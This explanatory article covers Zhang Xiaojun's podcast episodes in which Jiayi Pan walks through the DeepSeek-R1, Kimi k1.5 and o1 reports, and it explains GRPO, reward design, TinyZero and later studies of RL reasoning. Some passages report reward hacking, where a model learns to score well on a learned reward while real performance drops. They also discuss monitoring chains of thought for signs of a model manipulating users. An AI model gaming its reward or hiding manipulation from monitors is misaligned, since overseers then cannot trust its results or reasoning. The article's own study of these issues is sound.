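# Zhang Xiaojun's paper-reading episodes on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and OpenAI o1

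## What were these episodes, and who made them?

In early 2025 the Chinese journalist Zhang Xiaojun published a handful of long podcast episodes in which researchers read AI papers aloud and explained them as they went. Episode 89 (the R1 episode) came out on 4 February 2025 and runs for 2 hours and 49 minutes. Zhang's guest was Jiayi Pan, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley. They discussed reasoning models, language models that write out their working at length before answering. Pan went through the reports on DeepSeek-R1, from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, and Kimi k1.5, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, both of which were two weeks old. Pan also went through OpenAI's report on o1, the American model that both Chinese companies compared their own models with.

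The episode's subtitle is "the most beautiful algorithm is the cleanest" (最优美的算法最干净), which fits the two Chinese reports fairly well. *KIMI K1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) stresses that its method is simple and does without more complex techniques, such as searching a tree of possible next steps. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one of the two models in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) skipped the usual stage of showing the model worked examples.

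### Some vocabulary

A *base model* is a language model that has been through only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. It picks up a great deal of knowledge this way, but it hasn't yet been trained to use that knowledge for any particular task. Given a maths question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions, since plenty of the text it learned from looks like an exam paper.

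A *chain of thought* is the working a model writes before its answer. Suppose the question is what remainder 7 to the power of 100 leaves when divided by 5. Few people could answer immediately, and a model that had to give the answer as its very next word would have much the same difficulty. It might instead first write that 7 leaves a remainder of 2, so only the powers of 2 matter; that those leave remainders of 2, 4, 3 and 1, and then the pattern repeats; and that 100 is a multiple of 4, so the answer is 1. The model uses the steps it has already written to predict the next one, so it makes several easy predictions instead of one hard one.

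One way to get a model to do this reliably is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which starts from a finished solution like the one above, written by a person or another model, and adjusts the model until it tends to produce similar text. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) can work without a finished solution. The model attempts the question many times, and a reward scores each attempt, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the attempts that scored well more likely next time. The working before the answer can take any form, including forms that no human teacher would have thought to write down.

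The drawback of that freedom is that if the model never happens to produce the right answer, every attempt scores 0 and RL has nothing to reinforce. RL therefore depends a lot on what the base model can already do some of the time. SFT doesn't have this problem, but it makes the model depend on the examples people were able to collect. Developers usually combine the two.

A *reasoning model* is a model trained, by either method or both, to write a long chain of thought by default. People could already get ordinary chat models to work step by step by asking them to. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, R1 was new because it did this without an explicit prompt and because DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained a strong model to do so.

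### Why the episode came when it did

DeepSeek and Moonshot both released their models on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. In *Emergency Pod*, an English-language walkthrough made the same week, Nathan Labenz said the timing might not be a coincidence. He also noted that Moonshot's paper appeared a little later in the day than DeepSeek's, which reminded him of how OpenAI and Google race to announce things. The blog notes *deepseek R1 Kimi k1.5* (2025), dated the day of the release, also discuss the two reports side by side and already describe DeepSeek's work as a "paradigm shift".

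Both companies reported that they had caught up with o1. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, DeepSeek gave R1's score as 79.8% and o1's as 79.2%, while Moonshot reported 77.5% for Kimi k1.5. Much of the excitement, though, was about openness. OpenAI had been first with a model of this kind, but according to *deepseek r1 for beginners*, "many details remain under wraps". DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and use them commercially. Its licence also allowed people to train new models on R1's outputs.

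A week after the release, US technology shares fell. The *Digdeep Podcast* (2025), from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), devoted its February episode to the upheaval. The write-up describes "violent reactions in the press (and on the stock market)" and lists the questions many people were asking about who led the market, by how much, and whether AI needed as much energy and as many resources as people had assumed. In China, Zhang Huimin (2025) wrote in *How DeepSeek-R1 was created?*, an article in a Shenzhen University journal, that the model had shaken the technology world and drawn close attention from big companies and even the US government.

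Good explanations were harder to find. On 26 January Guangmi Li, who runs the investment firm Shixiang, brought together dozens of AI researchers, investors and practitioners for a closed-door discussion of DeepSeek. *A High Level Closed-Door Session Discussing DeepSeek*, Cosmia Nebula's (2025) English version of the account of that meeting, opens with the complaint that R1 had set off a frenzy while there was "a relative dearth of high-quality information about DeepSeek". Zhang's episode with Pan followed nine days after the meeting. Going through the papers with someone who knew how to train such models was a fairly direct way to fill the gap, though the episode took about three hours.

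### The host and her show

Zhang is a business journalist who specialises in Chinese technology. Her podcast's title, 张小珺商业访谈录, means roughly "Zhang Xiaojun's Business Interviews". She began it on 29 April 2022 and makes it through her own studio, whose name translates as "Language Is World". According to the show's own description, in Pod Engine's directory entry *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*, its conversations last two to seven hours and cover AI, the technology giants, venture capital and well-known people. The description also says that Zhang has won 13 journalism awards, including prizes from the Society of Publishers in Asia in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

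By 21 October 2026 the directory listed 161 episodes, most of them ordinary interviews. Recent guests include Qian Cheng of the robot-vacuum maker Ecovacs, who talked about fathers, sons and taking over a family company, and Lindon Gao, founder of the robotics company Dyna, who talked for three hours. StationLM's page on the show lists a year-end conversation from December 2025 with Guangmi Li, organiser of the closed-door session, about rival alliances among AI companies.

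Some of the interviews are quite technical. In July 2026, for example, Zhang spent three hours talking with You Kaichao about vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. That conversation was still about a person and a project, whereas in the paper-reading episodes the guest explains a text. These episodes are unusually easy to check because the papers are public and anyone can compare the explanation with the original.

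### The guest

Pan described himself on GitHub as a PhD student at Berkeley AI Research. Before Berkeley, he worked with research groups at the University of Michigan. He led the perception work for one group, which won Amazon's first Alexa Prize SimBot Challenge in 2023 with an assistant that talks with users as it carries out household tasks in a simulated home.

His research in the year before the episode was close to what he would explain in it. Much of it used RL to train models on tasks that take many steps. In *DigiRL* (2024), Pan and his co-authors trained a fairly small model, with about 2 billion parameters, to operate an Android phone. The model tried tasks, a second model judged whether it had succeeded, and training favoured whatever had worked. Its success rate rose from 17% to 67%. This is the loop of attempt, reward and adjustment from the vocabulary above, except that the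 score came from another model's judgment instead of a known correct answer. Another of his 2024 papers, *ArCHer*, deals with the difficulty of working out which moves in a task of many turns earned a reward that arrives only at the end. He also helped to build SWE-Gym, a set of real software problems for training programming agents.

In January 2025, Pan and five colleagues released TinyZero, a small-scale reproduction of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. So he had tried part of the R1 report's method himself before he discussed it with Zhang. He also had a stake in the approach, which may have influenced his view of how strongly the results support it.

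Pan kept working on the same subject. Later in 2025, he and his co-authors published Adaptive Parallel Reasoning, a method in which a model learns to split its chain of thought into parallel threads and combine the results. He also contributed to SkyRL, a system for training agents by RL on long tasks, and later moved to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

### The companion episodes

Zhang made at least two other episodes in the same format around this time. One goes through nine DeepSeek papers and is subtitled "a game for the brave" (勇敢者的游戏). A blogger's reading list on CSDN, *DeepSeek相关论文合集(评论补充)*, links to a video of the episode on Tencent News and lists eleven DeepSeek papers for people who want to follow along. The list doesn't show which nine Zhang and her guest chose, but it gives a fair idea of the topics. It runs from DeepSeek's first language model, in January 2024, to R1 a year later,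 and includes papers on model architecture, programming, images and theorem proving. It also includes *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, the RL algorithm that DeepSeek later used for R1.

Seen in that order, R1 looks much less sudden than it did to stock market investors. DeepSeek had been publishing on reasoning and cheaper model designs for a year, and several of R1's components had already been published.

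The other companion episode, dated 23 February 2025, lasts 2 hours and 36 minutes and covers the attention mechanisms of DeepSeek, Kimi and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax. Attention is the part of a language model that determines which earlier words are relevant to each word. The standard design compares every word with all the words before it, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. This is a problem for reading long documents and also for reasoning models, because a chain of thought can run to thousands of words and the model has to attend to them as it generates more.

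The listing for the February episode does not name the papers. One was probably *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which DeepSeek had published that month and which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote. Sparse attention reduces computation by comparing each word with only a selected part of the earlier text. Making fewer comparisons saves time only if the chips can carry them out efficiently, which is why the paper's subtitle includes the words "hardware-aligned". Pan had explained how to train a model to reason at length, whereas the February papers were about reducing the computation that this length requires.

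### What survives in writing

Very little text is available for the R1 episode, which runs nearly three hours. It has a listing and a summary on Podwise, a service that condenses podcasts with software, but no full public transcript is known. Pod Engine sells transcripts of 101 of the show's 161 episodes as part of a subscription, but its public page does not make clear whether the R1 episode, number 89, is among them. StationLM offers machine-made analyses of only three episodes, the earliest from December 2025. Even less text is available for the two companion episodes. The guests are unconfirmed for both, and so is the date of the one on DeepSeek's nine papers.

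The Podwise summary is useful as a rough guide to the topics discussed, but its sentences were written by software, not by Pan or Zhang, and at least one name in it looks wrong. The summary refers to a model called "R1.0", but DeepSeek's report describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1, and no R1.0. Most likely somebody said "R1-Zero" aloud and the software wrote the "zero" as a digit. The error matters because "R1.0" looks like the first version of R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RL alone, straight from the base model, whereas R1 was trained on some worked examples first. That difference is central to the argument over whether reasoning can emerge from RL by itself.

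## How were the three models trained, according to the reports the episode read?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, one of its two models, in a single stage of RL on the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It prompted the model to write its reasoning first and then its answer, each inside its own pair of tags, and gave no advice on how to reason. Training ran for 10,400 steps, and in each step the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions.

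The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over that time. The version available to Pan gave the final figure as 71.0%. DeepSeek expanded the paper in January 2026, adding training settings, scores for intermediate models and evidence about reward hacking.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

GRPO, the RL algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), starts from the observation that a score means little by itself. A correct answer to a question the model always gets right is no news, whereas a correct answer to one it nearly always gets wrong is worth reinforcing strongly. GRPO therefore compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same question. The result is the attempt's *advantage*:

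$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, mean(r) is the average reward in the group, and std(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two are correct (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the two correct answers and lowers that of the six wrong ones. If only one of sixteen answers were correct, its advantage would be about +3.87.

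If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question because no answer is better than another. Later researchers often discard such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model follows a wrong approach, then corrects itself and reaches the right answer, the wrong steps get as much credit as the ones that solved the problem. This is crude, but it means nobody has to judge individual steps.

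The rest of the formula limits how far the model moves. For each attempt, GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the attempt's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. These differ because DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and trained on them in 16 batches, so by the last batch the model had changed 15 times. Clipping keeps the model from changing too much in response to old attempts. If ε were 0.2, a correct attempt would stop contributing to training once it had become 20% more likely, and a wrong one once it had become 20% less likely.

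DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first RL stage of R1, which is so loose that a correct attempt could become eleven times as likely before the limit applied. The lower limit was −9, which never applied because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a low ε cuts off the training signal from many pieces of text and hurts performance, while a high one can make training unstable.

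The last term, $D_{KL}$, penalises the model for moving away from a *reference model*, an earlier copy of the model being trained. It is zero when the two assign an answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. DeepSeek gave it a small weight (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could change a lot as long as it did so gradually. Some later papers omit the penalty, including *Reasoning Curriculum* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use software tools in mathematics. The formula in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* also divides by the length of each answer, as many GRPO implementations do. Other researchers have criticised this division as a source of bias.

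### Why GRPO needs no value model

Before GRPO, the usual reinforcement learning method for language models was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO also compares each attempt's reward with an expected reward, but it gets the expectation from a second neural network, the *value model*, which predicts the eventual reward from a partly written answer. This network is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computation.

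It is also hard to train for this purpose. A reasoning model may write something wrong, then reconsider and recover, so it is hard to predict the final result from half an answer. GRPO avoids this prediction by using the group's average reward as the expected reward.

DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on a set of maths problems, using a smaller model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual default setting but came close after careful tuning. The argument for GRPO is therefore mostly that it needs less computing and is easier to use. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes the model as scoring its own attempts using estimates, which is slightly misleading. In R1-Zero's training, a fixed program scored each attempt, and the model's other attempts were used only to calculate the average score for comparison.

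### Simple rewards, and why DeepSeek wanted them

That program gave two equally weighted rewards, one for accuracy and one for format. To check accuracy in maths, the program compared the model's final answer, which had to be in a set form such as a box, with the known solution. In programming, it ran the model's code against test cases. The format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between the right tags, and neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained.

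This limits the questions DeepSeek could use. Its set of about 26,000 maths problems leaves out proofs, because it is hard to check automatically whether a proof is correct.

The alternative is a learned reward model, a neural network trained to score answers. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because they are prone to reward hacking, where the model being trained learns over a long run to produce answers that score highly for the wrong reasons. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the process.

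The 2026 version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives some direct evidence for this worry. When DeepSeek trained with a learned model of helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. DeepSeek therefore later used such rewards only briefly. This evidence is a single example with one reward model, so it doesn't show how bad the problem is in general.

DeepSeek also tried and abandoned two more elaborate methods. One was a *process reward model*, which scores each step of the reasoning instead of just the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. Automatic labels were unreliable, and human labels were too slow to collect at scale. Using a trained model to score the steps also brought back reward hacking.

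The other failed approach was Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo, which explores many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. There are vastly more ways to continue a piece of text than there are moves in a Go position. DeepSeek capped the number of branches, but this left the model stuck with mediocre solutions. The search also needed a good value model to guide it, and DeepSeek had trouble training one. DeepSeek added that its failures don't rule out either approach.

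### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at maths, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, and it was weak at ordinary writing. DeepSeek tried to fix these problems with R1, whose training was much more complicated.

DeepSeek started again from the base model. It first collected thousands of worked examples, the "cold-start" data, by having R1-Zero answer questions and keeping the solutions that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, another DeepSeek model rewrote more the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained the base model on these examples with SFT, then used RL with the same kind of rules as before, plus a reward for the proportion of the chain of thought written in the intended language. This extra reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it for readability.

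Next, DeepSeek used the resulting model to write a much larger set of examples and kept only the correct reasoning. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 more on subjects such as writing and translation. According to DeepSeek's own account, the second round of SFT, like the first, began from the base model, so only the examples carried over from the model that had just gone through RL. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) instead describes the second round as continuing from that RL-trained model.

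In the final stage, DeepSeek ran RL on a mixture of tasks. It still used rules to score the reasoning questions, and it used learned reward models to score helpfulness and safety. It included the general tasks and preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

| Test (score in %) | R1-Zero | After first SFT | After first RL | After second SFT | Final R1 |
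|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (maths) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The worked examples made the model far better at following instructions but, at first, much worse at maths than R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of the cold-start set. RL then recovered most of the loss on AIME. The later stages mostly improved usability, and the final R1 still scored below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad questions (CNMO) and on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science (71.5% against 75.8%).

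### Kimi k1.5

Moonshot began much as DeepSeek did with R1. After ordinary pre-training and SFT, it fine-tuned the model on a small set of long solutions that showed planning, checking and changes of approach. *KIMI K1.5* describes no Kimi counterpart to R1-Zero, so it can't show what RL would have done without those examples.

In the RL stage, Moonshot worked in rounds. Each round aimed to maximise

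$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y, y^*)\big] - \tau\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_i}\big)$$

The first part is the expected reward for answer $y$ to question $x$, given the known solution $y^*$. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\theta_i}$, the model at the start of the round, and τ sets the penalty's strength. The exact solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If τ is 1, a correct answer becomes about 2.7 times more likely relative to a wrong one. Moonshot trained the model towards this solution, then repeated the process from the updated model. It calls the method a variant of online mirror descent.

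In practice, the update is very close to GRPO. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the example of eight answers, the two correct ones would get +0.75 and the six wrong ones −0.25. A single correct answer in sixteen would get +0.94, only a little more, whereas under GRPO the value for a correct answer would rise from +1.73 to +3.87. Moonshot instead gave hard questions extra weight by choosing them more often.

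Moonshot also left out the value model, because it wanted Kimi k1.5 to practise noticing its mistakes and recovering from them. If one possible next step leads straight to the answer and another contains an error, a perfect value model would penalise the error, even though making it and then recovering is useful practice.

The two companies differed more over rewards. For maths, Moonshot used a learned reward model that writes out its reasoning before marking an answer correct or incorrect. It did so because a simple text comparison would reject a correct answer written in a different form, such as $(a+2)(a-2)$ instead of $a^2 - 4$. In Moonshot's spot checks, this model was about 98.5% accurate, compared with 84.4% for a conventional reward model.

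Moonshot's method conflicts less with DeepSeek's warning than it appears to, because Moonshot's judge compares an answer with a known solution. This makes it much harder to exploit than a judge of general quality. DeepSeek's 2026 revision endorses using a language model this way for short, well-defined answers.

To guard against reward hacking, Moonshot excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions, as well as any whose answer the model could guess within eight tries without reasoning. DeepSeek trained on about 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, where a lucky guess earns the full reward.

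Moonshot particularly emphasized long reasoning. It let the model work with up to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and found that performance improved as the reasoning grew longer. Very long attempts would normally hold up the rest of a training round, so Moonshot stopped attempts at a fixed limit, saved them and continued them in the next round, a technique called *partial rollouts*.

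Kimi k1.5 started to overthink during training, so Moonshot added a length reward. Among several attempts at one question, a correct answer gets +0.5 if it is the shortest and −0.5 if it is the longest, with the others in between. A wrong answer can lose points for being long but can't gain any for being short, so the reward doesn't encourage giving up early. The length reward slowed learning at the start, so Moonshot introduced it later in training. R1 had no such penalty, and DeepSeek acknowledges that the model sometimes overthinks simple questions.

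Moonshot also used the long-reasoning model to improve one that answers briefly, an approach it called "long2short". It tried averaging the weights of the two models, fine-tuning on the shortest correct answer out of eight, and training the model to prefer short correct answers over longer ones. Another round of RL with the length penalty and a lower limit on output worked best. The short model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 using an average of 3,272 tokens, compared with the 9.3% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o, its standard chat model at the time.

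### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

Pan had no comparable o1 paper to explain. In September 2024, OpenAI published a post and a system card, which mainly covers safety tests. The episode's "report" was most likely the post, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), because it covers how the model learned to reason.

The post mainly claims that o1 improved steadily both with more RL and with more time to think before answering. OpenAI plotted both results against computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. It also wrote that RL taught the model to correct mistakes, break down difficult steps and switch approaches. It did not name the algorithm, explain the reward, or describe the training data. R1 and Kimi k1.5 got similar scores with a fairly simple method, but we can't infer from this whether OpenAI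 used one too.

OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought and showed users a summary instead. Its reasons were user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the model's reasoning. It hoped to look for signs that a model was manipulating the user, for example. OpenAI argued that monitoring would only work if developers didn't train the chain of thought to look acceptable, so the chain might contain things they didn't want users to see.

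What OpenAI did is not entirely clear from the post, which also describes teaching the model safety rules and how to reason about them. DeepSeek's approach with R1 was still considerably different. It displayed the chain of thought and trained it to stay in one language and sound conversational, and its safety reward covered the reasoning as well as the answer. By OpenAI's argument, this training makes R1's reasoning nicer to read but less reliable as evidence of how the model reached its answer.

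### The scores in January 2025

| Test | R1 | Kimi k1.5 | o1, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 79.8 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 97.3 | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces (percentile) | 96.3 | 94 | 89 | 96.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 71.5 | – | 77.3 | 75.7 |

The two o1 columns matter because the Chinese companies compared their models with different o1 results. Moonshot compared Kimi k1.5's AIME score with OpenAI's September figure, and Kimi's was higher. DeepSeek used the newer o1, which Kimi k1.5 did not quite match. DeepSeek took its o1 figures from official reports because OpenAI's service was difficult to access from mainland China, so the models were not all tested under identical conditions.

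R1's lead on AIME was also tiny. The 2024 test has 30 questions, so 0.6 percentage points is less than a fifth of a question. On AIME 2025, which came out after R1's release, DeepSeek later measured R1 at 75% and o1 at 80%. The two models seem to have been about level at competition maths and programming, but o1 was well ahead on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, at 47.0% to 30.1%. The commentary *On DeepSeek’s r1*, written soon after the release, also put R1's output "a notch below o1".

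### What "clean" could mean

Without a transcript, the word "clean" in the episode's subtitle can only be interpreted. It most naturally refers to the central RL loop and its simple check of the final answer. Both Chinese companies trained their models without a value model, tree search or scores for individual steps, and each gave reasons why these could do harm.

R1-Zero fits this description best. R1 required two rounds of SFT, human annotators, and reward models for helpfulness and safety, while Kimi k1.5 used worked examples, a reward model and a length penalty. Much of the complexity had also shifted to choosing the questions, because a simple reward depends on the quality of the answers it checks. OpenAI disclosed too little for outsiders to tell whether o1's algorithm was clean.

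## Does reasoning emerge from reinforcement learning alone?

The best-known passage in *DeepSeek-R1* comes from a partly trained version of R1-Zero working on an equation with one square root inside another. After squaring both sides twice and reaching a fourth-degree equation, the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. DeepSeek called this an aha moment for its researchers too. Pan discussed the passage in the R1 episode, eleven days after announcing TinyZero.

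As RL went on, R1-Zero wrote longer chains of thought and more often checked its work or tried another approach, although nobody showed it examples of this during RL. This is a narrower claim than "the model taught itself to reason", and most of the later argument is about what the base model had already learned before RL.

The passage doesn't prove much. The published excerpt ends soon after the restart, with the model squaring both sides again, so readers can't tell whether the second attempt went better. The 2026 revision adds word counts, which are better evidence. Three experts listed words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and the model's use of them rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

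These counts are also hard to interpret because the list includes "but" and "however", and longer answers contain more words of every kind. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped as a result. Some of what looks like behavior the model learned late in training may come from this change.

### TinyZero

Pan and his colleagues tested the idea on Countdown, a game in which players combine a few numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 4, 6, 7 and 25 and the target is 87. A player might try 25 × (7 − 4) + 6 and reject it because it gives 81. But 25 × 4 is 100, which is 13 too many, and 6 + 7 is 13, so 25 × 4 − 6 − 7 works.

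A simple program can check such an answer, so the researchers could reward correct equations without showing the model how to find them. They started with a 3-billion-parameter base model from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. Pan reports in *TinyZero*, the project's code repository, that the model developed "self-verification and search abilities all on its own", and that anyone can repeat the experiment for under $30.

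In the thread on X that announced the project, Pan also described some quick comparisons:

- **Model size.** The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, guessed an answer and stopped. Models with 1.5 billion or more learned to search, check and revise.
- **Starting point.** An instruction-tuned model, which has already had extra training to follow requests, learned faster than the base model but ended up at about the same score.
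- **Algorithm.** PPO, GRPO and PRIME, a method that also gives credit for intermediate steps, all led to long chains of thought. Pan had not tuned their settings and did not rank them.

The group also tried multiplication. The model learned to break a product into easier ones instead of searching, so what it learned depended heavily on the task.

I think this is good evidence that checking the final answer can be enough to produce try-check-retry behaviour, at least in a game where that is the natural way to win. It's much weaker evidence about reasoning in general. A model could become very good at Countdown without getting any better at geometry, and Pan acknowledged in his thread that the group had validated the result only on this game. The experiment also doesn't show where the behaviour came from, because the Qwen2.5 models had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics.

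The smallest model's failure, though, resembles what DeepSeek saw at a larger scale. Its early RL runs, on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, didn't meaningfully improve AIME results, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only after it moved to models with at least 32 billion parameters. AIME is far harder than Countdown, so a model presumably has to be much better before it happens to produce enough correct answers for RL to reinforce.

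### What the base models could already do

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, March 2025) looked for the aha moment before any RL. Earlier researchers had noticed self-checking phrases in the base models used to reproduce R1-Zero, but they had not tested R1-Zero's own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Liu and colleagues gave it 500 competition maths questions with DeepSeek's prompt, and it already wrote things like "Aha! I can use this" and "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

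They then ran R1-Zero on the same questions. It reflected more often, so RL had increased the behaviour, but reflection was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. This weakens the simplest explanation, that the model discovers self-checking and improves because of it.

The Qwen models also make RL's contribution hard to measure. Liu and colleagues found that the models answered questions readily without any special prompt, and suspected that Alibaba had included question-and-answer text in pre-training. A badly matched prompt can hide this ability. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model averaged 7.9% across five tests with DeepSeek's prompt and 33.1% with the bare question. RL could bring it to roughly 40% from either starting point. That is a gain of about 7 points over the bare question but about 32 over DeepSeek's prompt, and much of the larger gain is RL repairing damage done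 by the prompt.

By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that RL barely improved a 3-billion-parameter base model from Llama, Meta's open model family. After they trained the model on more mathematical text, the same kind of RL worked much better.

DeepSeek's revision supports this emphasis on the base model. In it, DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base was trained on a significant amount of written reasoning, and that some of the web pages in its training data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include these answers deliberately. Still, "without demonstrations" describes only R1-Zero's RL stage, not the base model's earlier training.

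To test whether leaked reasoning from o1 could explain the result, DeepSeek ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. This is a pretty good answer to the worry about o1, but it doesn't rule out learning from people, who also write "wait, that's wrong" when they work through problems online.

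### Why longer answers are weak evidence

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many readers took this as a sign that it was learning to think harder. Liu and colleagues pointed out that the way the usual form of GRPO averages over an answer may also have caused the growth.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but its usual form then divides that advantage by the answer's length. In the earlier example of eight attempts, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. Each token of a wrong answer therefore gets a penalty of 0.0058 if the answer is 100 tokens long, but only 0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Among correct answers, each token of a short one gets a larger reward. The model therefore drifts towards short correct answers and long wrong ones. On hard questions, where most attempts fail, this can make answers longer even if the extra text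 is useless.

Liu and colleagues removed the division by length and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They compared it with ordinary GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Under ordinary GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed, which Dr. GRPO largely prevented. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy. So some of the growth seems to accompany learning, but we can't tell how much from length alone.

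It's unclear how far this applies to R1-Zero. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* divides by length, but the one in *DeepSeek-R1* does not, and DeepSeek did not release its training code. The problem may be more relevant to the reproductions. Liu and colleagues found that all five of the popular open-source PPO implementations they examined divided by length, although PPO's formula does not. One was veRL, the package Pan used to build TinyZero.

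### One attempt or a hundred

A different way to ask whether RL adds ability is to give the base model more chances. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a measure called pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving the question is

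$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model gets each of two questions right 2% of the time. Given 128 attempts, it has about a 92% chance of solving each one at least once. Suppose RL then raises the success rate on one question to 60% but lowers the other to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%, but the average chance of solving a question within 128 attempts falls from about 92% to 50%.

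Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in real models. They tested models before and after RL training, using maths problems, programming tasks and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per question, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. In one of their own training runs, single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of questions the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

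A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the RL-trained model had one for 23 of 25. The programming results are also evidence against guessing, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

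The RL-trained model doesn't seem to fall behind the base model only because its answers are too similar to each other. It still fell behind when the researchers increased the randomness of its output to match the base model's. They also found that the base model would have been quite likely to write the RL-trained model's solutions itself, though they tested this on only two AIME problems.

By contrast, distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, produced a 7-billion-parameter model that beat its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. That model was trained on R1's solutions. DeepSeek also compared RL and distillation on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its single-attempt score on AIME 2024 was 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of RL and 72.6% after training on R1's outputs instead.

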